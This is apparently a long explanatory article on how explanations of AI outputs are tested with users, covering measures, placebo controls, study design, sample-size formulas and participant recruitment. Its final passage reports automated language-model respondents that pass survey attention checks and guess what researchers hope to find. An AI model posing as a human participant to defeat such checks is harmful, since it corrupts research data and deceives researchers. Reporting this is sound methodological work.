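# How explanations of AI outputs are tested with users: questionnaires, interviews, task experiments and eye tracking

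## What is being tested when users evaluate an AI's explanations

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops methods for giving people reasons for an AI system's outputs. It arose because many of the most accurate models, including neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, cannot be understood by inspecting them. In user evaluations, researchers test whether explanations help people by showing them explanations and recording what they think of them, learn from them and do with them. The participants are mostly end users, meaning anyone who uses an AI's output or is affected by it, rather than the engineers who built the system. Researchers use questionnaires, interviews, prediction tests, decision tasks and eye trackers. Some of these instruments measure what users have understood, while others measure only how satisfied users say they are, and much of the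 field's difficulty lies in distinguishing the two.

### One refused loan, explained three ways

A man applies for a 48-month loan. A model estimates a 70% likelihood that he is a bad credit risk, and the lender refuses. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) takes a case like this from a public set of German loan applications from the 1970s. The lender could explain the refusal in at least three ways.

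A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. SHAP, the most widely used method for data in tables, scores the loan's length by comparing the model's predictions with and without that feature for every combination of the other features. The score is a weighted average of the differences. The applicant would see a list of signed numbers such as +0.135, with the loan's length at the top. For images, the scores appear as a heatmap called a saliency map.

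A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. For this applicant, the explanation might be that the model would have approved the loan if the repayment period had been 24 months. He learns little about how the model weighs one feature against another, but he learns something he could act on.

For the third kind, a language model turns the attribution scores and the applicant's details into a paragraph of prose. Van den Bulck and colleagues generated a text explaining to the applicant that 48 months is far above the average of about 18 among approved applicants, that his low checking-account balance also counted against him, and that his credit history counted in his favour. Researchers also combine the kinds. For example, the system in *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) turns several counterfactuals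 into written advice. Lenders have a legal reason to care about readability, since Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of decisions based on high-risk systems, which include credit scoring.

The language model that writes a prose explanation can misreport the attribution. In the German data, having no checking account counts in an applicant's favour, which sounds wrong. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that the small model gpt-4o-mini never described this and two similar features correctly. Across four datasets, it gave the right direction of influence for 71% of the main features, compared with 99% for the best of the five models tested. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, report a loan explanation from an even smaller model that reversed three of the four factors in its prompt. This is a single case,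 but the text was fluent and an applicant could not have noticed the errors.

Testing is needed to find out which kind of explanation serves users best. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports an experiment with loan applications in which participants understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones, although six participants called the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read.

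### Six things a study may measure

An evaluator might show one of these explanations to the applicant, or to a loan officer who receives the AI's recommendation and makes the final decision. The evaluator must then choose what to record.

| Measure | Definition | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How good users say the explanation is | The applicant rates the explanation from 1 to 5 |
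| Perceived understanding | How well users say they understand the AI | The applicant agrees or disagrees with "I understand how the system decides" |
| Demonstrated understanding | What users can show they know about the AI in a task with right and wrong answers | The applicant predicts the model's decision on another application |
| Trust | How far users say they trust the AI | The officer rates her trust in the recommendations |
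| Reliance | Following the AI's advice; overreliance is following it when it is wrong | The evaluator counts how often the officer adopts right and wrong recommendations |
| Decision quality | How often the final decisions are right | The evaluator compares the officer's decisions with the known outcomes of past loans |

A user can score high on one of these and low on another. Suppose an applicant without a checking account reads a clear, polite paragraph that lists the missing account among the reasons for the refusal. He rates the explanation five out of five and agrees that he understands how the system decides. When the evaluator asks whether the missing account counted for or against him, he wrongly answers that it counted against him. The explanation has made his mental model, the set of beliefs a user holds about how an AI works and when it fails, less accurate, and neither rating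 shows this. Another applicant may dislike a bare list of SHAP scores and still work out from it that the length of the loan decided the outcome.

Trust and reliance can also diverge. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, Stumpf, Teso and Daly treat reliance as a behaviour that can indicate trust but does not entail it. A loan officer with forty files left may adopt every recommendation while telling the evaluator that she distrusts the system. Her decisions may even be good. If the AI is right in nine cases out of ten and she alone would be right in seven, copying it raises her accuracy to nine in ten, but she learns nothing about the model and repeats all its errors. Decision quality is also hard to measure in lending because, as Stumpf and colleagues point out, nobody ever learns whether a refused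 applicant would have repaid.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and computed scores

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and how close the task is to real use. Later reviews build on this scheme.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, loan officers might process applications with the AI's recommendations and explanations, while the evaluator counts how many of the AI's errors they catch. Experts with little time can do a shorter or partial version of the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a human helps another person do the same task.

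Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks. Lay participants can stand in for loan officers, so the study costs less and can be larger. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given application (forward simulation), or work out which change to an application would turn a refusal into an approval (a form of counterfactual simulation). Choosing between two explanations records a preference, so it belongs with measures of satisfaction. The simulation tasks have right answers, but bank staff are not employed to do them. They are proxy tasks, so the evaluator has to argue that success at them bears on the decisions people make in practice.

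Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. A program scores the explanation, for instance on how few features it contains or how accurately it reflects what drove the AI's output, which is called faithfulness. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or explanation in question, but also allowed it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. The earlier experiments matter because a researcher who reports that a new method yields shorter explanations is assuming that shorter explanations help people.

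Faithfulness is one of the scores researchers compute most often. For a feature attribution, a program typically deletes or alters features in the order of their scores and measures how quickly the model's prediction changes. A fast change means that the explanation gave high scores to features the model really used. For the loan paragraphs, Van den Bulck and colleagues had a second language model extract each claim, then compared the claims with the SHAP scores. Both calculations compare the explanation with the model, so neither measures whether a person understands it. A printout of every branch of every decision tree in the lender's model would be perfectly faithful, but it would not help applicants understand the decision.

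Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the link between faithfulness and understanding in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They asked 200 people to predict how an AI would classify curves on a graph, with a heatmap marking the part of each curve that supposedly determined the classification. The researchers simulated the AI by scripting its outputs, so they could set the overlap between the heatmap and the decisive part at exactly 100, 85, 70 or 55%. With fully correct heatmaps, participants predicted 69% of the outputs correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 got at least 80% right, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% overlap the average fell to 54%, and reducing the overlap to 55% made no further meaningful difference.

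Baer and colleagues used artificial curves and tried only one style of explanation, so their percentages will not carry over to loan applicants. But many participants could not predict the AI even from explanations with perfect faithfulness scores, so faithfulness does not guarantee understanding. Computed scores are also poor substitutes for people's opinions. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), the usual automated scores for counterfactuals matched people's quality ratings only weakly, whether singly or in combination.

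Explanations still need to be faithful to the model. The applicant without a checking account had no trouble understanding his paragraph, but he came away with the wrong idea of how the model worked. A false explanation that is easy to follow will pass a study that tests only whether people understand it.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Explanations in the XAI literature are usually evaluated without participants, according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026). Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a research librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of scientific papers and preprints. The first search returned 18,254 English-language papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable",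 "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". The second search kept the 253 papers whose title or abstract also had "human", "user" or a similar word just before a term such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview".

Three people scored each of the 253 papers by hand and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, they found that 128 (54%) had tested their explanations with people, and they found no such test in the other 109. The 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, later reported that Suh had expected 30 or 40%.

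The 0.7% is best read as a minimum. The team did not read the 18,001 papers that the second search excluded, and the figure counts all of them as having no user tests. That search covered only titles and abstracts, and its terms did not include "user study", "participants" or "survey", which are common in descriptions of such tests. For example, the abstract of Baer and colleagues' experiment with 200 people contains none of the search terms. The first search was also broad enough to include papers that mention explainability without proposing any explanation that could be tested.

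Other counts are higher. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024) started from 1,655 papers and had 149 left after checking for user tests, even though it excluded work on images and robots. However, its search terms favoured papers concerned with users, which inflates the share. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users. They also note that if their own search had missed nine out of ten tests, the share would still be only 7%. The true share is probably several times 0.7%, but still a small minority.

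Many of the tests in the 128 papers were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many participants they had, some relied on two or three experts, and many asked little more than a yes-or-no question about whether people thought the output was explainable.

### What the existing studies measure, and what they call it

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, gathered 97 papers with user tests from five years of nine leading conferences on AI and human-computer interaction, and sorted them by what they measured. The most common measure was trust (31 papers), followed by demonstrated understanding (25), perceived understanding (22), the quality of decisions made with an AI's help (20) and satisfaction (10). A paper can count under several headings, and nine measured both kinds of understanding. Seventy-two papers did not directly test what users knew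 about the model, though some tested something close to it, such as whether users could spot a biased model. The choice of measure affects the conclusion, because explanations tended to raise perceived understanding in these studies but had mixed effects on demonstrated understanding.

Results are hard to compare across studies because researchers do not share a vocabulary. Rong and colleagues count agreement with the AI's decisions as "observed trust", while Stumpf and colleagues count it as reliance. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth presented preliminary results from a review of 160 publications, which proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating XAI systems. Many of these properties were synonyms or overlapped. Speith suggested that evaluators specify whether they are testing a person's understanding of the explanation, the output or the model, since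 each requires different questions.

Studies vary as much in their instruments as in their terms. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* reviewed 73 user studies and identified 30 separate components of a good explanation. Only 19 of the studies used an evaluation framework that another study in the sample had also used. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) found the same lack of standardisation and validation in 65 studies. Two papers on loan decisions can therefore both report that explanations improved "understanding" when one asked applicants to rate a statement and the other had them predict the model's next refusal. Readers can tell which was measured from the wording of the questionnaire item or the design of the task.

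## Choosing the comparison, the order of conditions and the sample size

Suppose loan officers who see an AI's recommendation and an explanation decide 80% of their files correctly. They might have done as well with the recommendation alone, or with no AI. The figure means little without a comparison group and enough people in both groups to tell a real difference from chance.

### What each comparison group isolates

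An experiment on decisions can have up to four groups. In the loan case they would look like this:

| Group | What the officer sees | What the evaluator cannot tell without this group |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The application | Whether officers do better with the system than without it |
| AI alone | The application and the AI's recommendation | Whether a gain comes from the explanation or from the recommendation |
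| AI with a placebo explanation | The same, plus a text or chart that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the AI | Whether a gain comes from the content of the explanation or from the mere presence of one |
| AI with the real explanation | The same, with the real explanation in place of the placebo | Whether the explanation does anything at all |

The measured benefit of explanations depends heavily on whether the experiment includes an AI-alone group, which gets the AI's predictions without explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments in which people made decisions with right and wrong answers. People who had an AI's predictions with explanations outperformed people without any AI by 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). They outperformed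 people who had the predictions alone by only 0.09 standard deviations. An experimenter who compared only the explained AI with no AI would have credited the explanations with a gain that came mostly from the predictions. Haag also excluded 82 of 235 otherwise relevant reports because they had neither an AI-alone group nor a no-AI group.

Tests of understanding need a slightly different baseline, because participants who have to predict the AI's next decision can learn a good deal just from watching its earlier ones. The natural comparison is a group that sees the same outputs without explanations, and a no-AI group is not needed.

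The groups should also read the same description of the system, except for the part being tested. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes two experiments on whether people expect more and perform differently just because they are told that an adaptive AI is supporting them. If only one group reads that it is working with "advanced explainable AI", the evaluator cannot separate the effect of that phrase from the effect of the explanation.

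### Random bar charts as a placebo

A placebo explanation gives participants something to read or look at without telling them anything about the AI, though it may make the AI's output seem more carefully thought out. Comparing against a placebo matters most in studies that rely on ratings, since users have rated placebo explanations just as satisfying as useful ones. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which compares explanations of chess puzzles, also argues for a tougher baseline than no explanation.

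*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) describes an early large experiment that used a placebo. The researchers recruited 796 people on the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk and showed each person ten pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings. For each pair, participants saw both models' predictions for one listing, the error of each prediction, and a bar chart of the features each model weighted most. They then chose the model they expected to be more accurate on new listings. The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and they tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer.

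Each participant saw one kind of chart throughout. Three kinds showed real weights: SHAP scores, or the coefficients of one of two simple linear models, ridge regression and lasso regression. The placebo charts showed randomly chosen features with random weights. All the charts had the same design. Half the participants saw models with 19 features, and the other half saw models with 27.

| Correct choices | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random weights (placebo) |
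|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with 19 features | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% | 49.5% |
| Models with eight more | 69.5% | 54.3% | 46.7% | 60.2% |
| Both | 61.6% | 54.2% | 50.9% | 54.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so without the placebo group, the 69.5% for SHAP would have looked like a gain of almost 20 points. The placebo group, who saw random charts, scored 60.2%, which cuts the gain to about nine points. People who saw ridge charts did worse than the placebo group.

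Random charts cannot help anyone choose, so something else on the screen must have helped the placebo group. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants picked the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions warned them against it. That rule gives the right answer for five of the ten listings in the smaller version and six of the ten in the larger one, almost exactly matching the placebo group's scores. The placebo therefore revealed that participants could find right answers without a useful explanation, which a comparison with guessing would have hidden.

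The experiment had no group without a chart, so it cannot show whether random charts did harm. Some pairs of models were also easier to tell apart than others. With 19 features, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440 for accuracy on the test listings, so participants had almost no difference to detect. The two models behind the SHAP charts in the larger version scored 0.648 and 0.286, and this wider gap may explain some of SHAP's lead.

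For prose explanations, an evaluator can use a text written for a different case as a placebo control. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues did this in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) with paragraphs explaining forecasts of a household's energy use. The paragraphs raised the confidence of two language models standing in for human readers, and the placebo control showed that the rise came from the presence of text rather than its content. This result is a reason to run the test with people, but it cannot replace that test.

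If a placebo explanation is borrowed from another case, its details may not fit. An applicant for a 48-month loan will notice a paragraph about his 12-month loan, so the evaluator has to take the text from a similar case or remove such details. Even then, the placebo may mislead him. If participants do better with the real explanation than with the placebo, but no better than with the AI alone, then most likely the placebo hurt their performance and the real explanation didn't help. An experiment with a placebo therefore still needs a group that gets the AI without any explanation.

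### One condition per person, or all of them

Researchers can assign different people to each condition (a between-subjects design) or put the same people through every condition (a within-subjects design). Participants differ a great deal in ability and effort. A within-subjects design removes most of this variation by comparing each person's results across conditions, which allows a much smaller sample.

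The trouble is that participants learn. An officer who has worked out from the explanations that the model penalises long loans still knows it when the explanations disappear. To deal with practice and fatigue, evaluators counterbalance the order: half the participants start with condition A and half with condition B. Four conditions have 24 possible orders, but a well-chosen set of four is enough:

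1. no AI, AI alone, real explanation, placebo
2. AI alone, placebo, no AI, real explanation
3. placebo, real explanation, AI alone, no AI
4. real explanation, no AI, placebo, AI alone

Each condition appears once in every position and follows every other condition exactly once.

Counterbalancing works if the first condition affects the second equally in either order, but with explanations it often doesn't. Suppose people predict 55% of an AI's outputs correctly without explanations and 69% with them, and that they retain what the explanations taught them. Participants who start without explanations score 55% and then 69%, while those who start with them score 69% both times. The average without explanations is then 62%, and the measured benefit shrinks from 14 points to 7. The evaluator can check for this by comparing only the first condition each person did, but that discards half the data.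 Because of this carryover, Haag excluded experiments in which participants went through several kinds of support. People who have seen the real explanation may also recognise a placebo as fake.

Between-subjects designs are therefore safer for testing what people have understood, but they need more participants. A mixed design recovers some of the precision lost by comparing different people. Dinu and colleagues gave each person one kind of chart but had everyone judge the same ten listings, in shuffled order. Which listing a person judged affected difficulty more than almost any other factor in the experiment, so groups that had judged different listings would have been hard to compare.

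Order also matters within a single condition, because the AI's errors may come early or late. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, by Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, summarises a 2021 experiment by Nourani and others in which people who saw the AI succeed early came to rely on it too much, while people who saw it fail early underestimated it. Pesenti and colleagues then ran two larger experiments, with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked where an AI had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box.

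In the first experiment, the AI placed 60% of the boxes correctly for every group. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed level for the third. On difficult images where the AI had misplaced the box, the final boxes of the group that saw most of the errors early overlapped the AI's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Ratings of the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness were nearly identical across the three groups (3.06, 3.11 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale). The effect on behaviour was small, but a questionnaire alone would not have shown it. In the second experiment, participants believed that the AI had been updated between two sessions, and its earlier accuracy no longer affected how far they agreed with it.

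Shuffling the cases separately for each participant spreads order effects evenly over the groups. Order also matters in training. According to *To Err Is AI!* (2024), a tutorial on an AI's strengths and weaknesses can leave users with a bad first impression if the weaknesses come first.

### A real model or a simulated AI

Pesenti and colleagues could rearrange their face detector's errors because they simulated the detector. Researchers who simulate the AI (a method also known as Wizard of Oz) decide how often it is wrong, on which cases and in what order. They can also know the right explanation for each output. For a trained neural network, there is no independent record of why it produced an output, and different XAI methods can give different reasons for the same output. Baer and colleagues knew the right explanation for each of their curves because they had inserted the peak or valley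 that determined its class.

Writing the explanations by hand makes a study less realistic, because the researcher may produce ones that no current method could generate from a real model. For this reason *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) left out Wizard of Oz studies, although this excluded work on systems at an early stage of development. A real model also makes errors that a researcher would not think to script, and its explanations are sometimes wrong or hard to read, as they will be in use.

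A real model is also harder to control. Dinu and colleagues trained real models on real Airbnb listings and had to accept the accuracy they got, which is why the gaps between the models were uneven. Researchers can partly solve this problem by running a real model on many cases and selecting a set in which, for example, exactly 30% of the recommendations are wrong. The errors and explanations are then genuine, but the error rate is not the one users will meet in practice.

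The choice between a simulated AI and a real one depends on the research question. A simulated AI suits questions about people, such as how much error in an explanation they can tolerate. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular lender's explanations help its staff needs the lender's model.

### How many participants

Two probabilities go into the calculation. Alpha is the risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, usually 80%. Each corresponds to a point on the normal curve, called a z-value: 1.645 for a 5% test that looks for a difference in one direction only, and 0.842 for 80% power. The evaluator also needs the expected SD in each group and the smallest difference worth detecting. For two separate groups:

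n per group = (z for alpha + z for power)² × (SD1² + SD2²) / difference²

Baer and colleagues planned with an SD of 0.173 in every group, on the assumption that participants' accuracy would spread evenly between 35% and 95%. To detect a difference of 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points, the formula gives:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.173² + 0.173²) / 0.086² ≈ 6.18 × 0.0599 / 0.0074 ≈ 50

The real scores varied more, with an SD of 0.237 among people who saw fully correct heatmaps and 0.179 among people whose heatmaps were 85% correct. Detecting the same difference of 0.086 would then require about 74 people per group, and detecting the observed difference of 0.066 would require about 126. The experiment had 51 people per group, so the smallest difference it had an 80% chance of detecting was about 0.10.

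The scores varied widely because correct heatmaps helped only some participants, and evaluators can expect the same in other studies. An SD taken from a pilot without explanations is therefore likely to be too small. The difference used in the formula should be based on a judgement about what would matter in practice, because a difference observed in one small study may be far from the true one. Halving this difference quadruples the required sample size.

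When Haag's averages are expressed in SD units, the term (SD1² + SD2²) in the formula equals 2. Detecting the advantage of AI with explanations over no AI (0.52 SD) then takes about 46 people per group, while detecting its advantage over AI alone (0.09 SD) takes about 1,500. An experiment with 50 people per group would detect a true effect of 0.09 SD only about one time in eight.

If the same people do both conditions, the bracket becomes SD1² + SD2² − 2r × SD1 × SD2, where r is the correlation between each person's two scores. With the planning figures above and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 25 people in total, compared with 100 in two separate groups. The smaller sample is enough only if doing the first condition does not distort people's scores in the second.

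The formula assumes one score per person. For designs with several factors and many answers from each participant, researchers can simulate the expected data many times and count how often the planned analysis detects the effect. Pesenti and colleagues used this method and found that they needed at least 330 people, each judging 40 images.

### When a study finds no difference

A finding of "no significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one, especially when the sample is small. In one of the energy-forecast tasks in Lukassen and colleagues' study, participants answered 41.7% of the questions correctly without the prose explanation and 39.2% with it. The difference was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds of a correct answer with the explanation ran from about half to about one and a half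 times the odds without it, so the explanation could have considerably reduced or improved accuracy.

Evaluators often want to show that one explanation is as good as another, for instance that applicants learn as much from a short paragraph as from a long one. A non-inferiority test is designed for this. The evaluator sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and tests whether the data rule out a loss that large. The evaluator has to set the margin before collecting the data, because afterwards it is easy to find one that the result satisfies.

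Baer and colleagues set theirs at 0.10, which corresponds to two extra mistakes in 20 predictions, and combined the non-inferiority test with an ordinary one:

| | Loss of 0.10 or more ruled out | Loss of 0.10 or more not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Significant loss | Small but detectable | Meaningful reduction |
| No significant loss | No meaningful difference | Inconclusive |

Accuracy was 0.066 lower when the heatmaps were 85% correct than when they were 100% correct, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. The result was inconclusive because the ordinary test did not show a difference and the second test did not show that 85% was as good as 100%. Without the second test, the lack of a significant difference could have been misreported as evidence that 85% was as good as 100%.

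Reducing correctness from 70% to 55% lowered accuracy by 0.019, and the second test ruled out a loss of 0.10. This evidence is weakened by the fact that people with 70% correct heatmaps already scored barely above guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A margin has to be smaller than the benefit that could be lost. The label "meaningful reduction" can also mislead, because it covers cases in which the true loss may be smaller than the margin.

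If the evaluator expects the two explanations to be equally good, the same formula gives the sample size for a non-inferiority test, with the margin in place of the difference. With standard deviations of 0.237 and 0.179 and a margin of 0.10, the test needs about 55 people per group.

### Preregistration and open materials

In a preregistration, researchers deposit their hypotheses, sample size, main measure, exclusion rules and planned analysis in a public archive before they collect data. Readers can then compare the plan with the published paper. Preregistration is particularly important in user studies of explanations because they tend to record many measures. If an explanation has no effect and the researcher tests six unrelated measures at the 5% level, the chance that at least one comes out significant is about 26%. Without a registered plan, the researcher can report that the explanation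 "works" because satisfaction rose, and leave out the test of understanding that showed no effect. Baer and colleagues registered the accuracy of participants' predictions as their main measure and reported the satisfaction ratings as exploratory.

Such plans seem to be uncommon. Collins (2025), who has read several hundred papers in the field, writes in the blog post *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that preregistration is negligible, and estimates that fewer than 10% of papers have openly available data. When Collins asked researchers for data and materials, about one in five replied within a day and most never replied. These are one person's impressions, but Haag had a similar experience when eight authors did not answer a request for the standard deviations missing from their papers.

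Experiments with weaker methods tended to report larger benefits from explanations. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, based partly on how researchers had assigned participants to groups and whether they had linked to an analysis plan. The average advantage of explained AI over AI alone was 0.05 SD in low-risk experiments (too small to distinguish from zero), 0.11 SD in those with some concerns and 0.28 SD in high-risk experiments, though there were only four of these. An experiment could be rated low-risk without a link to an analysis plan, so preregistration alone cannot explain the pattern.

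The broadest survey of these practices is *Position*, an International Conference on Machine Learning paper in which Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies. They found that most of the studies lacked a comparison with a baseline, a placebo explanation, or what other researchers would need to reproduce them. Most also lacked a discussion of their limitations, and used participants and tasks that had little in common with real users and applications.

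## Finding participants and checking that their answers are real

Once evaluators know how many people they need, they choose whom to recruit. To test loan explanations, they could recruit loan officers, refused applicants, students, or members of an online panel, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

### Panels, students, experts and people affected by the decision

| Source | Cost and numbers | Why people take part | Relevance to the loan case |
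|---|---|---|---|
| Online panel | A few pounds each; hundreds of people within days | Pay | Many have applied for credit, few have assessed an application |
| Students | Little or nothing; usually dozens | Interest, course credit or a favour | Young, educated and often familiar with AI |
| Domain experts | Costly working time; usually small numbers | Professional interest or an employer's request | Loan officers make the real decision |
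| People affected by the decision | Hard to reach without the lender's help | A stake in the outcome | Refused applicants are the readers of the explanation |

Recruiting participants from a panel is cheap. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), 136 members of the Prolific panel earned £6.68 an hour for a median of 22 minutes, or about £2.45 each. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) paid 48 people £6.50 each to rate six explanations in *XAI-Arena*. At £6.50 each, recruiting the 3,000 people needed to detect the average advantage of explained AI over AI alone would cost £19,500 before fees.

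Students may take part without pay, but they are often unusual users. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) relied on 28 volunteers, all bachelor's, master's or doctoral students. Eighteen of them rated their familiarity with language models at the top of a five-point scale. If they can predict a model's answers, that is only weak evidence that people who rarely use one can too.

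Experts have little time to spare. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, point out that clinicians are hard to recruit, and that using lay people for early feedback instead can make a study less valid. Larger expert samples are possible, though. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, describe an experiment in which 70 healthcare professionals used different explanations to improve a model's training data.

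Evaluators who cannot reach the people affected by a decision sometimes ask other people to imagine being in their place. In a Japanese study by Tominaga and others, participants imagined that a lender had refused them a loan and rated how willing they would be to follow different pieces of advice. These ratings may not match what real applicants would do, because someone imagining a refusal can agree to repay in 24 months instead of 48 without having to find the money for the larger instalments.

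### When lay people can stand in for experts

Lay participants are good enough when the task needs only common knowledge, or knowledge the evaluator can teach in a few minutes. For example, evaluators can use them to test whether a bar chart makes clear which feature counted most against a loan applicant. If most of them misread the chart, the evaluator has found a design fault before taking up any loan officer's time.

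Panel members are poor substitutes for professionals when a task depends on professional knowledge. A loan officer may know that a seasonal worker's income dips every winter, and so notice that the AI has misjudged him. A panel member lacks this knowledge and may follow the AI's advice only because they have no basis for questioning it. Officers also work under time pressure and answer for their mistakes. How often lay people follow an AI is therefore weak evidence of how often officers would.

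Using people who know about AI in place of lay users can mislead too, because they respond differently to explanations. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 XAI user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. Only 14 were aimed solely at domain experts, while 152 were aimed only at lay users. Of those 152, 107 gave no sign that the researchers had asked participants about a technical background.

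### How far researchers generalise

The same review examined how researchers chose their sample sizes and how widely they applied their results. Peters and Carman accepted almost any reason for a sample size, including a power calculation, a rule of thumb or a limited budget, but 194 of the 220 papers (88.2%) gave none. The 26 papers that gave a reason tended to have larger samples.

In 150 papers (68.2%), the researchers generalised beyond the people they had tested or meant to study, for example by writing about what "users" or "people" prefer. In 127 of these papers, they gave no reason for their sample size. However, the 68.2% figure depends on a strict rule that counted a paper if it contained even one broad sentence. Verb tense also mattered, since "users prefer" counted as a generalisation but "users preferred" did not. The problem in some of the 150 papers may therefore be loose wording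 more than mistaken inference.

Peters and Carman also found no clear evidence that quantitative studies with broader conclusions had larger samples. This result is fragile, since a relationship appeared when they excluded 14 papers that had not been peer-reviewed. A larger sample also doesn't justify a broader conclusion if everyone in it comes from the same narrow group.

Participants tend to come from a narrow range of countries. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 user studies from the same period. Ninety-nine did not report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 (81.3%) had only participants from countries that psychologists call WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Nine had only participants from elsewhere, and 11 had a mixture. In 193 of the 206 papers, the researchers showed no awareness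 that culture might affect how people respond to explanations.

Participants' culture may affect how they respond to explanations. In the psychological studies that Peters and Carman cite, Americans tended to explain a person's behaviour by beliefs and character, while participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China gave more weight to social roles, norms and circumstances. Like the Americans' explanations, most XAI methods focus on internal causes, in this case the system's workings. One tutoring program told students that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level, and Peters and Carman suggest that some users might prefer to hear that the exercise had suited most other students at that level. But the psychological studies were about human behaviour, and none of the 206 XAI studies tested whether the same differences apply to explanations of machines. The uneven sampling across countries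 is well documented, but its effect on results is still a conjecture. Evaluators can at least report participants' countries and limit their conclusions accordingly.

### Checks on attention and effort

People who take part for pay may hurry, and an evaluator who never meets them needs some way of noticing.

A comprehension question before the task, such as what a red bar on the chart means, catches people who skipped or misread the instructions, but not those who understood them and later stopped trying. Some people also pass by guessing. Xu and Malkin (2026) note in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that Prolific requires researchers to allow a second attempt. With two attempts at a question with four options, a guesser has a 50% chance of passing. The question should be about the task, not the AI's behaviour. If an evaluator excludes everyone who cannot name the features the model relies on,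 only the people the explanation helped will remain.

Attention checks are items with a prescribed answer, such as "select 'disagree' on this line". They detect careless clicking, but experienced panel members learn to spot them and may barely read anything else.

A minimum completion time helps detect people who click straight through, and a maximum leaves less opportunity to look up answers. Either limit can affect the groups in an experiment unequally, because a long explanation takes longer to read than a short one. For example, a maximum that is reasonable for a bar chart may penalise careful readers of a four-paragraph text.

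Paying a bonus for correct answers gives participants a reason to concentrate, and works for tests in which they predict the AI's output. It can't be used with ratings, which have no correct answer. It also rewards anyone who gets outside help, and it may make participants try harder than users would at work.

Preregistered exclusion rules stop evaluators from dropping inconvenient participants afterwards, but they can still bias the comparison between groups. Suppose a rule removes 5 of 100 people from the group without explanations and 25 of 100 from the group that had to read long ones. The remaining 75 are probably more patient than the 95, which may raise their scores. It is safer to exclude people based on checks they take before they are assigned to a group, or to also report the results with everyone included.

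### Answers written by language models

Attention checks were designed to catch inattentive people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. It also gave consistent answers on rating scales, answered comprehension questions about short texts, and could work out what the researcher hoped to find. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) found that even small, freely available models passed every attention check in their test survey.

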